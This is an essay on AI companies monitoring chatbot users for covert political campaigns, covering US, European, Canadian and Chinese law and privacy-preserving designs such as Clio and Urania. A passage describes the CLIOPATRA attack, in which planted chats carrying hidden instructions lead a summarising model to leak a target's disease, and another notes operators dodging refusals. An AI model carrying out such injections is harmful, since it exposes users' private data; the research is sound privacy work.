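Sceptics can point out that news about court orders and police referrals hasn't stopped people from using chatbots. Tran and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million, and Saha put them at more than 800 million by November 2025. The number of users would be unlikely to double if monitoring frightened most people.

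This is a good argument against a general panic, but we can learn almost nothing from it about small groups. If all 200,000 dissidents and exiles in the earlier hypothetical example gave up ChatGPT, it would lose 0.025% of its 800 million users, which is too few to notice in the total.

User counts also don't capture people who keep using a service but change what they write. The exile might still ask ChatGPT for recipes every day but write her articles elsewhere. Much of the growth may also come from people who have never heard that staff or police can read a chat, in which case it would not show that they are unafraid of being watched.

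None of the chatbot studies above measured whether dissidents, journalists or activists write less about politics because of monitoring, so critics of monitoring can't assume that they do. Interviews would help, although the most frightened people are the least likely to agree to one.

An AI company could run a better test by showing a plain notice about human review to some users, chosen at random, and having software compare how much users with and without the notice wrote about politics over the next few months. Staff wouldn't need to read anyone's chats. The test would measure the effect of telling people about monitoring, which is the part a company can most easily change. It would still miss everyone who had already decided not to open an account.

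## What do free-speech and privacy laws allow?

To stop the monitoring rather than work around it, a user needs a law that limits it. Which laws help depends on whether the company chose to monitor, was pressed to by a government, or is required to by law. American law largely lets companies monitor by choice. It forbids officials to coerce them, but users find coercion hard to prove. European law also restricts voluntary monitoring. Chinese law requires AI companies to act on forbidden political content and report it to the state.

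### When an American company chooses to monitor

The US First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, but it doesn't bind private companies. If OpenAI scans the secretary's ten comments about the dam and bans her account, she has no First Amendment claim against it, even if it banned her because somebody there disliked her opinion. She would have to argue that OpenAI broke its contract, its privacy promises or a consumer protection law.

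The law protects a user's writing against the government. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *Same old playbook, new target* that prompting a chatbot is itself protected speech because the user chooses words to convey or seek ideas, even though software writes the reply.

The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous political writing. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for the unsigned ones. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court accepted that Ohio could fight fraud, but struck down the law behind the fine because it also covered leaflets that misled nobody.

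Under *McIntyre*, Ohio couldn't make the secretary sign her leaflet, but OpenAI can still ask for her name, link it to her drafts and ban her for hiding it. *McIntyre* protects the contractor less, because the Court left room for narrower disclosure rules. A separate American law also requires many people who do political work for foreign governments to register.

A company can also forbid speech that a state must allow. McIntyre worked almost alone, so the name she signed suggested a group that barely existed. If she had written the leaflet with Claude under Anthropic's current policy, she might have broken its rule against misleading people about "how widely a view is held".

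### When officials put pressure on a company

Officials can't avoid the First Amendment by getting a company to censor for them. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives at Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

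In law, an official coerces a company if someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's power over the company, what the official communicated and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can also count as coercion. Officials may still criticise opinions they dislike and try to persuade companies to agree.

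Suppose a state regulator tells OpenAI that its application to power a new data centre will go more smoothly if it acts against the dam's opponents. OpenAI then lowers the score at which its software flags comments about the dam. This looks like coercion under *Vullo*. If an FBI agent instead gives OpenAI a list of accounts that he thinks belong to a foreign ministry, and OpenAI investigates and decides for itself whether to act, that looks like ordinary information sharing.

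A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still get nothing. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 because the law hadn't been clear enough when Vullo acted. Officials who do the same thing now should find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

A user who sues must also prove that the government caused what happened to her. *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, concerned federal agencies that had urged social media companies to act on posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The agencies included the FBI, according to the Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users sued. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. They hadn't shown that federal officials,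 rather than the platforms, had probably caused the restrictions on their posts, according to FIRE's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Court didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful.

The secretary would have the same difficulty. OpenAI already forbids deceptive campaigns, so even if an official had complained about her, OpenAI could say it would have banned her anyway. To prove otherwise, she would probably need the messages between the official and OpenAI, and she may not know any exist. Sperry (2024) concludes in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that such pressure from officials may go unchallenged unless the companies sue. A company that needs government permits and contracts may prefer not to sue.

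Others welcomed the ruling. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the ruling cleared the way for officials to tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that threaten elections. Free Press, a media advocacy group, thought officials should sometimes be encouraged to share facts about foreign interference. They have a good point, because an intelligence agency may know who pays the contractor when OpenAI doesn't.

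FIRE is more worried about threats from officials. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* gives the example of Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, who sent OpenAI a letter threatening to investigate it after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal pressure on platforms was unconstitutional. His letter was about ChatGPT's answers, but an official could use a similar threat to make a company monitor its users. FIRE's proposed SMART Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications with AI companies about moderating content. A user like the secretary could then find out whether a federal official had complained about her.

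### Is fear of monitoring enough to sue?

If OpenAI regularly told a federal agency which political requests it had flagged, and the secretary stopped writing about the dam because of it, an American court might well refuse to hear her case.

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the army helped put down riots in Detroit in 1967, it began collecting information about political activity that might lead to disorder, and stored it in a computer data bank in Maryland. Most came from news reports and other publications, and some from agents who attended public meetings. Opponents of the system sued, arguing that its existence deterred them from lawful politics.

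The challengers lost 5–4. The majority held that a "subjective 'chill'" can't replace "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The Court had struck down earlier measures for their chilling effect, but those had required something of the people who challenged them, such as a written request to the post office before it would deliver certain political mail.

The plaintiffs in *Laird* had also weakened their own case. Their lawyer admitted that they weren't "cowed and chilled" themselves, but said that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Requiring plaintiffs to have been chilled themselves is a problem because the people whom monitoring frightens most are probably the least willing to sue.

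Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought it obvious that the plaintiffs could sue. He pointed to allegations that the army had sent undercover agents into civilian groups and kept files on almost every activist political group in the country, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People.

The secretary's case would be somewhat stronger, because her drafts were private, whereas the army had relied mostly on public information. It would be stronger still if the agency had acted against her. In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided unanimously that a state's subpoena for a nonprofit's donor information injured the nonprofit before any court had enforced it. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena's mere existence would deter donors.

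If a state demanded the names of everyone in the residents' association who had asked ChatGPT about the dam, the association could rely on that ruling. But a court would have to extend it, because the demand would go to OpenAI rather than the association. The ruling is less useful to someone who knows only that a monitoring system exists.

### Europe restricts the companies as well

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly to companies, so a user in France can object to OpenAI's scanning without showing that a government was involved.

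Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process certain kinds of personal data, including data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies. For example, a company may process such data if the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the data public, or if the processing is necessary for a legal claim or for a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law.

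None of these exceptions clearly covers political monitoring. A user who writes a private draft hasn't made it public, and clicking "accept" on general terms probably isn't explicit consent to political analysis. Exposing foreign propaganda serves the public, but to use the public-interest exception a company needs a law that supports its work, not just a belief that the work is valuable.

The extra protection may apply even if a company never records anyone's opinions, because opinions can be deduced from other data. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that the extra protection applied because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the name. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that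 the protection applies whether or not the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company wanted to make it.

A classifier that labels the secretary "anti-dam" would almost certainly be processing data about her political opinions. One that labels her comments "political campaigning" might be too, since anyone who opened the flagged text could see which side she was on. A wrong label would also count, so if the classifier labelled her a supporter of the neighbouring government, OpenAI couldn't defend the label by showing that it was false.

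The rulings may not apply this broadly, because every email provider stores messages that reveal political opinions, and the GDPR presumably doesn't make ordinary email illegal. A court could distinguish between storing text for users and sorting users by what they write about. Neither ruling concerned an AI company looking for covert operations, so how they apply to political classifiers remains uncertain.

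This gives companies a legal reason to look at behaviour, such as shared payment cards, before they look at what people wrote. But if investigators then read the comments and search for them on social media, they raise the Article 9 problem again.

The GDPR also gives people the right to ask a company what data it holds about them. The secretary could use it to ask about flags, although the company may withhold some details whose disclosure would harm other people's rights. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, particularly decisions that use data about political opinions. It is unclear whether losing a chatbot account is serious enough. A propagandist who lost his job along with his account might come closer to that standard than she would.

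### Can a European state make companies monitor?

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence in Article 8 and free expression in Article 10. It binds states, so nobody can sue OpenAI in the European Court of Human Rights. A state that made OpenAI scan political drafts could be sued there, and would have to show that the scanning had a basis in law and was necessary in a democratic society.

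The Convention can also matter when the company monitors users by choice, because states have to protect people from some intrusions by private parties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read messages that a worker sent from an account he had opened for business. The European court ruled against Romania because Romanian judges hadn't properly checked, among other things, whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. A privacy policy might fail the same test if it told users only that the company monitors for misuse.

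People who fear surveillance but can't prove it affected them can challenge it more easily in the European Court of Human Rights than in US courts. Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. In 2015 the court still let him challenge Russia's secret surveillance system, because it could affect any phone user and Russian law offered no effective way to complain. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court found that Russia had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights by requiring messaging services to store everyone's messages and give the security services access. Russia is no longer a party to the Convention, but these decisions still guide cases against countries that are.

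The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses monitoring duties more directly. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty on companies to monitor what users send or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities may still order a company to act on particular content. Under Article 7, companies don't lose their legal protections merely because they investigate voluntarily.

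The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover chatbots, because it regulates services that carry or store other people's information, or help people search for it, and a chatbot writes much of its text itself. OpenAI treats ChatGPT as covered for reporting purposes. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes both the ordinary chat service and the search function, and records no orders from EU member states under the DSA in 2025.

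In August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) by designating it a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission also described it as a "hybrid service" (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that chats don't necessarily involve a web search and that it is unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They think that even without a separate designation, the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

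OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, which includes assessing and reducing risks to elections and to fundamental rights, among other things. These aims may conflict, since an official worried about foreign propaganda may want more scanning than one worried about free expression. If Article 8 covers chats, the Commission can't require OpenAI to scan everything.

The designation could also fill a gap in the evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. They could ask how many political conversations OpenAI's software flagged and how many its reviewers cleared, although OpenAI might argue that such requests can't cover the chat function.

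The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies another reason to monitor. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess. Harmful manipulation essentially means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

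Companies that sign the code agree to test for the risk, reduce it to an acceptable level and keep watching for it after release. The code mentions monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, and training the model to refuse certain requests is another. It doesn't require companies to read every political draft or report the writers, but a company could still cite it as a reason for scanning a user's letter.

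### Should companies have to report their users?

The strongest recent demands for reporting concern violence. In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left nine people dead. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the suspect in June 2025, after its software flagged it and staff reviewed it, but hadn't told the police. OpenAI said the information it had then didn't meet its threshold for telling them (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). It has since changed its rules and says it would refer the same account to the police today.

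Canadian ministers weren't satisfied. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for a new online safety bill, accused OpenAI of "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, alleging that it should have alerted the police. No court has ruled on that claim.

Miller's bill, C-34, would create a regulator and give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly". Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes measures to reduce harmful content and intervene in conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the law couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament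 in late September. Officials expected passage to take about a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months.

These proposals could affect political writing, though they aren't aimed at it. A company has to examine peaceful users to find a violent one, and a later government could add foreign interference to the list of things companies must look for. Before the bill appeared, the legal scholar Michael Geist objected to the idea in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He pointed out that Canada's previous online harms bill, which lapsed in 2025, had exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child abuse, had not required companies to search for harmful content. The government had added those safeguards after critics attacked an earlier plan as surveillance.

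Mandatory reporting would also increase the harm from false positives. If the company in the earlier example had to report every flag, the police would receive the names of about 600,000 innocent people and 5,400 operators. Bruno, who supports C-34, accepts that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He objects that nobody outside the company can currently examine the threshold. The same problem exists with political flags, and outside audits could fix it without a reporting duty.

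US federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but it doesn't require them to search for it. If it required them to search, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and apply the constitutional limits on searches to them. A law that made companies scan for political deception would raise the same problem and also face a First Amendment challenge.

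FIRE says that when companies scan users' requests and may report them to the police, users must choose between risking a visit from officers and giving up a useful tool. EFF is more concerned about the records companies keep. Participants in a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies, academics and rights groups, were less definite. Abdalla reports that they saw real tradeoffs between keeping data for safety and collecting less for privacy.

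Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told the same meeting that AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, may have access to her email, workplace messages and browsing history. A duty to monitor everything an AI system handles could therefore cover letters the secretary never meant to show a chatbot.

### Political monitoring in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages national unity, or is violent or pornographic.

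Article 14 requires providers that find illegal content to stop producing and spreading it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If they find a user using the service for something illegal, they must act against the account, for instance by warning, restricting or suspending the user, then keep the records and report that too.

The Measures bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping prompts that identify a user. These privacy protections are little help to a critic of the government, because the law itself requires providers to keep records and report what they find.

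The technical steps, from scanning to account bans and stored records, resemble those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares the rules behind them.

| | China's generative AI rules | Monitoring by OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is forbidden | The state | Mainly the company, within the law |
| Main political target | Content that the state considers a threat | Hidden identity, sponsorship or coordination |
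| Telling the authorities | Required when the provider finds illegal content or use | Usually the company's decision, unless a legal demand or reporting law applies |
| Who can expose abuse | Courts and media that the ruling party controls | Independent courts and media, if they learn of it |

Suppose the dam is in China and a resident asks a local chatbot for one comment opposing it, which she will sign with her real name. Her request wouldn't break Anthropic's rule against concealment, because she has deceived nobody. But the Chinese provider has to consider whether officials would see her comment as a threat to public order. It risks punishment if it misses something they care about, and probably risks much less if it blocks a harmless complaint, so it has good reason to be overcautious.

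An American company can be overcautious too, but its users can usually switch to a competitor with different rules. In China, the resident can legally switch only to services that have to follow the same Measures.

The difference depends more on law and institutions than on software. An American official who wanted to find the dam's opponents could use the scanners AI companies already have, but he would need to choose what the scanners flag and make the companies report it. The First Amendment forbids him to do that to suppress the opponents' views, but after *Murthy* the opponents may struggle to prove in court that he did.

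## Could covert campaigns be caught with less reading of people's writing?

American law leaves AI companies largely free to decide how they monitor, so a user's privacy depends heavily on the design a company chooses. Several designs would let staff read less of what people write, but each loses some evidence.

### Studying groups of chats

In aggregate analysis, software summarises and groups many conversations so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. The best-documented system is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Clio* (2024). The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

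1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and notes features such as its language and what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
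4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

The secretary's request for ten comments about the dam might end up in a group titled "write public comments on local infrastructure". An analyst would see the group's title, description and size, but none of her comments.

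To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost as well in each of 15 languages. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as extremism and drug manufacturing. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples.

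In a test on 5,000 real conversations, their automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. They define private information broadly enough to include details that identify a village of 100 people, so a description that named a small valley should fail the audit.

### Can outsiders get the private details back?

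The automated auditor may be less reliable than these results suggest. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which they had filled with real chats from a public dataset and made-up medical chats. Their attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the user's disease.

If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention the known facts and contain hidden instructions to reveal the disease. If Clio puts the target's chat in the same group, the group reaches the minimum, and its description may name the disease. Otherwise, Clio discards the group.

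With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. The attack was much harder in larger datasets. An attacker who knew five symptoms and answered only when confident identified the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats and 2% among 100,000, and every answer was correct. Across the four model families tested, 163 descriptions leaked a disease. Clio's auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them a perfect privacy score.

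A government might try something similar against a dissident by planting chats about her cause and her home town. Simpler tests can catch some leaks. *CanaryBench* (2026), for example, checks whether group summaries repeat uniquely identifying text, but a system that passes could still leak in other ways.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant chats in the data. According to the paper's appendix (2026), the attacker would have to plant them without knowing the dates or the researchers' questions, then get them past random sampling and human review.

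Privacy specialists at Imperial College London also tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording. An activist organisation that gave all its members the same template might be recognised the same way.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out the case in which researchers, or people close to them, know a study's design and plant chats themselves. The objection is fair, because Anthropic treats planting chats and shaping a study as separate risks. But nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system.

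Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any possible result E, a system M must satisfy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about a single conversation from the result. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, adding the secretary's chat can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 25, the limit is about 72 billion times, which guarantees almost no privacy.

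Urania does this by adding random noise when it groups and counts the conversations. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania uses a noisy count to select the most common keywords in each group. Another model then writes the description from those keywords alone. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline, in which the model that writes the summary receives only keywords and a noisy group size.

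Even with ε at 25, Urania resisted the *CLIOPATRA* attack better than Clio did. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time against Urania and 100% of the time against Clio. Kairouz, a Google researcher, worked on both Urania and the attack, so independent tests would be welcome.

The noise makes Urania's descriptions less informative. The more basic problem for catching covert operations is that the noise protects the contractor's chat just as much as the secretary's. If adding one conversation can't noticeably change the result, the result can't expose an operator who had only one conversation.

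### Tracing a group back to its members

Minimum group sizes also hide small operations. Suppose an operation had 30 accounts with 100 political chats each, and the rest of the 60 million users in the earlier example had one each. A random sample of a million chats would contain about 50 from the operation. If a group needed at least 50 chats to be shown, the operation might barely appear, provided all its chats landed in the same group. If a group needed at least 50 accounts, the operation's 30 accounts could appear only if other people's chats were grouped with theirs.

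A company could analyse all the chats instead of a sample. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing 60 million would cost only about $29,000. But the company would still need to lower the minimums to detect small operations, and Anthropic plans to raise them substantially in future research.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations, but that promise covers only the aggregate research. The two kinds of work aren't entirely separate, because Anthropic passes aggregated results to its Safeguards team when a research run turns up violations.

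The safety runs can find abuse that isn't visible in any single chat. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No conversation broke the rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. A covert campaign that used a hundred accounts to request one harmless comment each might look similar.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio on them. Staff reviewed the resulting groups of conversations, and some led to further runs, limited reading of chats, and bans. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules then prohibited. We can't judge from this how well Clio would find covert campaigns, although Anthropic did use it in the influence-for-hire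 case of 2025.

Staff also need to be careful with group titles. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm. The secretary's group could get a title about fake grassroots comments even if most of its members were honest.

Aggregate analysis therefore saves staff a lot of reading as long as the groups look harmless. But the secretary and the contractor made the same request, so Clio would probably put their chats in the same group. If staff opened that group to find him, they might read her chat too.

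### Waiting for evidence from outside

An AI company could instead wait for a social network or a researcher to find fake accounts, then search its records for the text those accounts posted. Staff would read only the chats that matched. Fake accounts are the evidence most likely to distinguish a covert campaign from ordinary political writing.

Companies sometimes do this already, as OpenAI did with "No Bell". But if Anthropic had relied only on outside evidence, it would have missed most of the nine influence operations in its September report unless someone else found them.

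Outsiders would have struggled to find the private chats in which operators impersonated an Iranian activist, or the internal reports in the Chinese police case. Waiting also means the public sees the propaganda before anyone acts.

A text match can implicate innocent people, such as a journalist who pasted propaganda into ChatGPT for translation. Searching only text the model wrote would avoid most of these mistakes. The secretary's comments would still match if her neighbours posted them, so the company would need good evidence that the accounts were fake before it searched.

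A government could also order OpenAI to use the same search tool for a reverse prompt search. Storing only fingerprints of the text, which are short codes calculated from it, would limit the damage if hackers stole the records. It wouldn't prevent the government's search, because OpenAI could calculate the fingerprint of a leaflet that the police supplied and search for a match.

### Looking at behaviour before text

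A third option is to let staff read the text only when an account's behaviour gives them a reason to. They could first check for shared payment cards, unusual timing, or many accounts on one device. Such signs might have exposed the Bangladeshi operation, which used 29 Claude accounts.

Companies already use this kind of evidence, but usually alongside what users write. Tamkin and colleagues describe accounts that all used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic banned the accounts for coordinating, and says it generally doesn't ban users for a single explicit chat. But Clio found the accounts by comparing what their users had written.

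Monitoring only users' behaviour, and not their writing, would probably miss a careful operator who uses one account and works at an ordinary pace. It might also have missed the plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, which came to light through one user's requests.

Behavioural records can also be sensitive. A hostile government may learn more from a dissident's payment details and connection history than from a dull draft. And checking behaviour first doesn't guarantee less reading. If a behavioural check flagged 1% of 60 million innocent users, staff would still have to examine 600,000 people.

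### Letting the model refuse

A model can refuse a plainly deceptive request without anyone reading the chat or keeping a record of it. If the contractor asks for ten comments from invented residents and adds that he will post them from fake accounts, Claude can decline. OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on refusals.

The contractor can get around a refusal by leaving out the fake accounts or by taking his request to another model. The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal. A refusal also doesn't help the people an operation targets, because nobody warns them.

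Tamkin and colleagues note that a model may still refuse a harmful request that a classifier fails to flag, so refusals reduce the harm from missed flags. A company could therefore set a higher threshold for flagging political requests and rely on the model to refuse the most obviously harmful ones. It would read fewer innocent people's drafts, but it would lose the leads that refused requests can provide.

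### Keeping less, or processing chats in private

Companies could also delete chats sooner, since hackers can't steal deleted drafts and governments can't demand them. But investigators often need old text. If OpenAI had erased every chat after seven days, its investigators could not have compared the plan against Takaichi with the status report from about two weeks later.

A tip that arrives three months after the contractor posts his comments would be useless for the same reason. As a compromise, the company could delete unflagged chats quickly and flagged ones as soon as a reviewer clears them. It could keep a banned operator's text and payment details for longer.

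Ordinary encryption protects a chat on its way to the company, but the model needs readable text to answer. Private processing goes further by running the model in a sealed part of a server, built so that even the company operating it can't see what is inside. Meta has published a technical description of such a system. Abdalla reports that experts see encryption and private processing as possible ways to manage the conflict between safety and privacy, but that the protection depends on how a company implements them.

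A classifier could run inside the sealed area and send out only the type and severity of a suspected problem, much as OpenAI's August preview does for business customers. The company would know that an account had triggered a warning about covert influence but couldn't check whether the warning was right. Banning people on unchecked warnings would be a bad idea because so few of those flagged are operators.

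The company could ask the user to unlock the chat. The secretary might agree and the contractor would probably refuse, but a dissident might also refuse, for good reasons, so a refusal wouldn't prove much.

### The two requests under each design

The table shows what each design would probably reveal about the dam requests if the company used it alone.

| Design | The contractor | The secretary |
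|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | Visible as part of a group; staff can identify him only by tracing it to accounts | Probably in the same group, so staff may read her chat too |
| Outside evidence | Caught if someone exposes his fake accounts and the company still has his text | Left alone unless someone mistakes her neighbours for fake accounts |
| Behaviour first | Caught if he links many accounts; probably missed if he makes one request from one account | May look suspicious if members share the village hall's laptop |
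| Refusal | Gets his comments unless he reveals the deception | Gets her comments unless the model is overcautious |
| Shorter retention | Escapes if his fake accounts come to light after deletion | Her draft disappears sooner, along with evidence that might clear her |
| Private processing | Triggers at most a warning that staff can't check | Nobody reads her draft, but a false warning is hard to disprove |

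A company could combine these designs. The model would refuse openly deceptive requests, and staff would usually start an investigation because of outside evidence. They would then use account links to find the rest of the operation and read drafts last. The contractor would probably get his comments and post some of them before anyone noticed, but the secretary would have a much better chance of keeping her draft private.

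The delay would do less harm when hardly anyone sees a comment than when an impostor is gaining a dissident's trust. A company might therefore reserve earlier and more intrusive checks for cases where someone appears to be impersonating or tracking a real person.

### Rules for the reading that remains

Some investigations will still require staff to read chats. The next table lists safeguards that would limit this reading or let outsiders check it, alongside what the companies now publish.

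| Safeguard | How it could work | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish |
|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | Staff need two separate signs of an operation, at least one from outside the draft | No threshold for political chats; Anthropic limits access to designated staff |
| Access log | The company records who opened each chat and why, and someone outside the team checks | No count of political chats opened |
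| Notice | The company tells users about a review once it closes the case | OpenAI says it may notify users of enforcement; neither company promises notice to people it clears |
| Appeal to a person | Someone who had no part in the ban examines the evidence and gives reasons | Both accept appeals; Anthropic publishes totals for all bans together |
| Political figures | The company counts accounts flagged, read, cleared, banned and restored | None, though Anthropic breaks down its child safety reports |
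| Outside audit | Independent experts test flags, reviews and bans | Anthropic's audit of research summaries |
| Limits on sharing names | The company gives authorities a user's identity only after a legal demand, except in emergencies | Both reserve the right to share data on their own initiative |

The threshold would need an exception for users who openly describe a plan to deceive people. Without one, staff might have had to ignore the request about Takaichi until they found a second sign. The exception should cover only a stated plan, because almost any political draft could look suspicious to someone already worried about it.

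The company has to wait until an investigation ends before notifying people that it read their chats, or the contractor could learn of it, destroy evidence and open new accounts. Once the company had cleared the secretary, it would have much less reason for secrecy. It could tell her when someone read her chat, what kind of concern prompted the review, and that it had deleted the flag. Some people would find such a notice alarming, but it would let them challenge a mistake they would otherwise never hear about.

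The Imperial College audit is a useful precedent, but it covered only the released data. Anthropic's threat model for that data excludes the company's internal use of Clio and its general handling of user data, so a clean result does not show how often staff open political chats or whether they ban the right people.

Auditors could test enforcement without reading real users' chats by setting up test accounts. Some would behave like the secretary, others like the contractor, and a few like an exile who uses a VPN. The auditors would then count how many of each kind the company flagged, opened and banned. For the test to be realistic, the accounts would need a history, and the company's investigators could not know which accounts were tests.

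Clio could help with a second test. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of chats with how worrying Claude considered the group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the differences showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged chats in which people asked for help with their CVs or discussed the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures.

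Anthropic could do the same for its political flags and publish a list of the kinds of harmless writing it found. Letters to councillors might cause many of the flags. The comparison would miss errors that Claude and the classifiers share, so auditors would still need some cases that people had judged.

Companies could still help each other under a limit on sharing names. If OpenAI caught the contractor, it could send a social network the ten comments and the fake accounts that posted them, and the network could remove those accounts without learning his name. If OpenAI were wrong and the comments were the secretary's, the network could see that real neighbours had posted them, and no official would have received her name.
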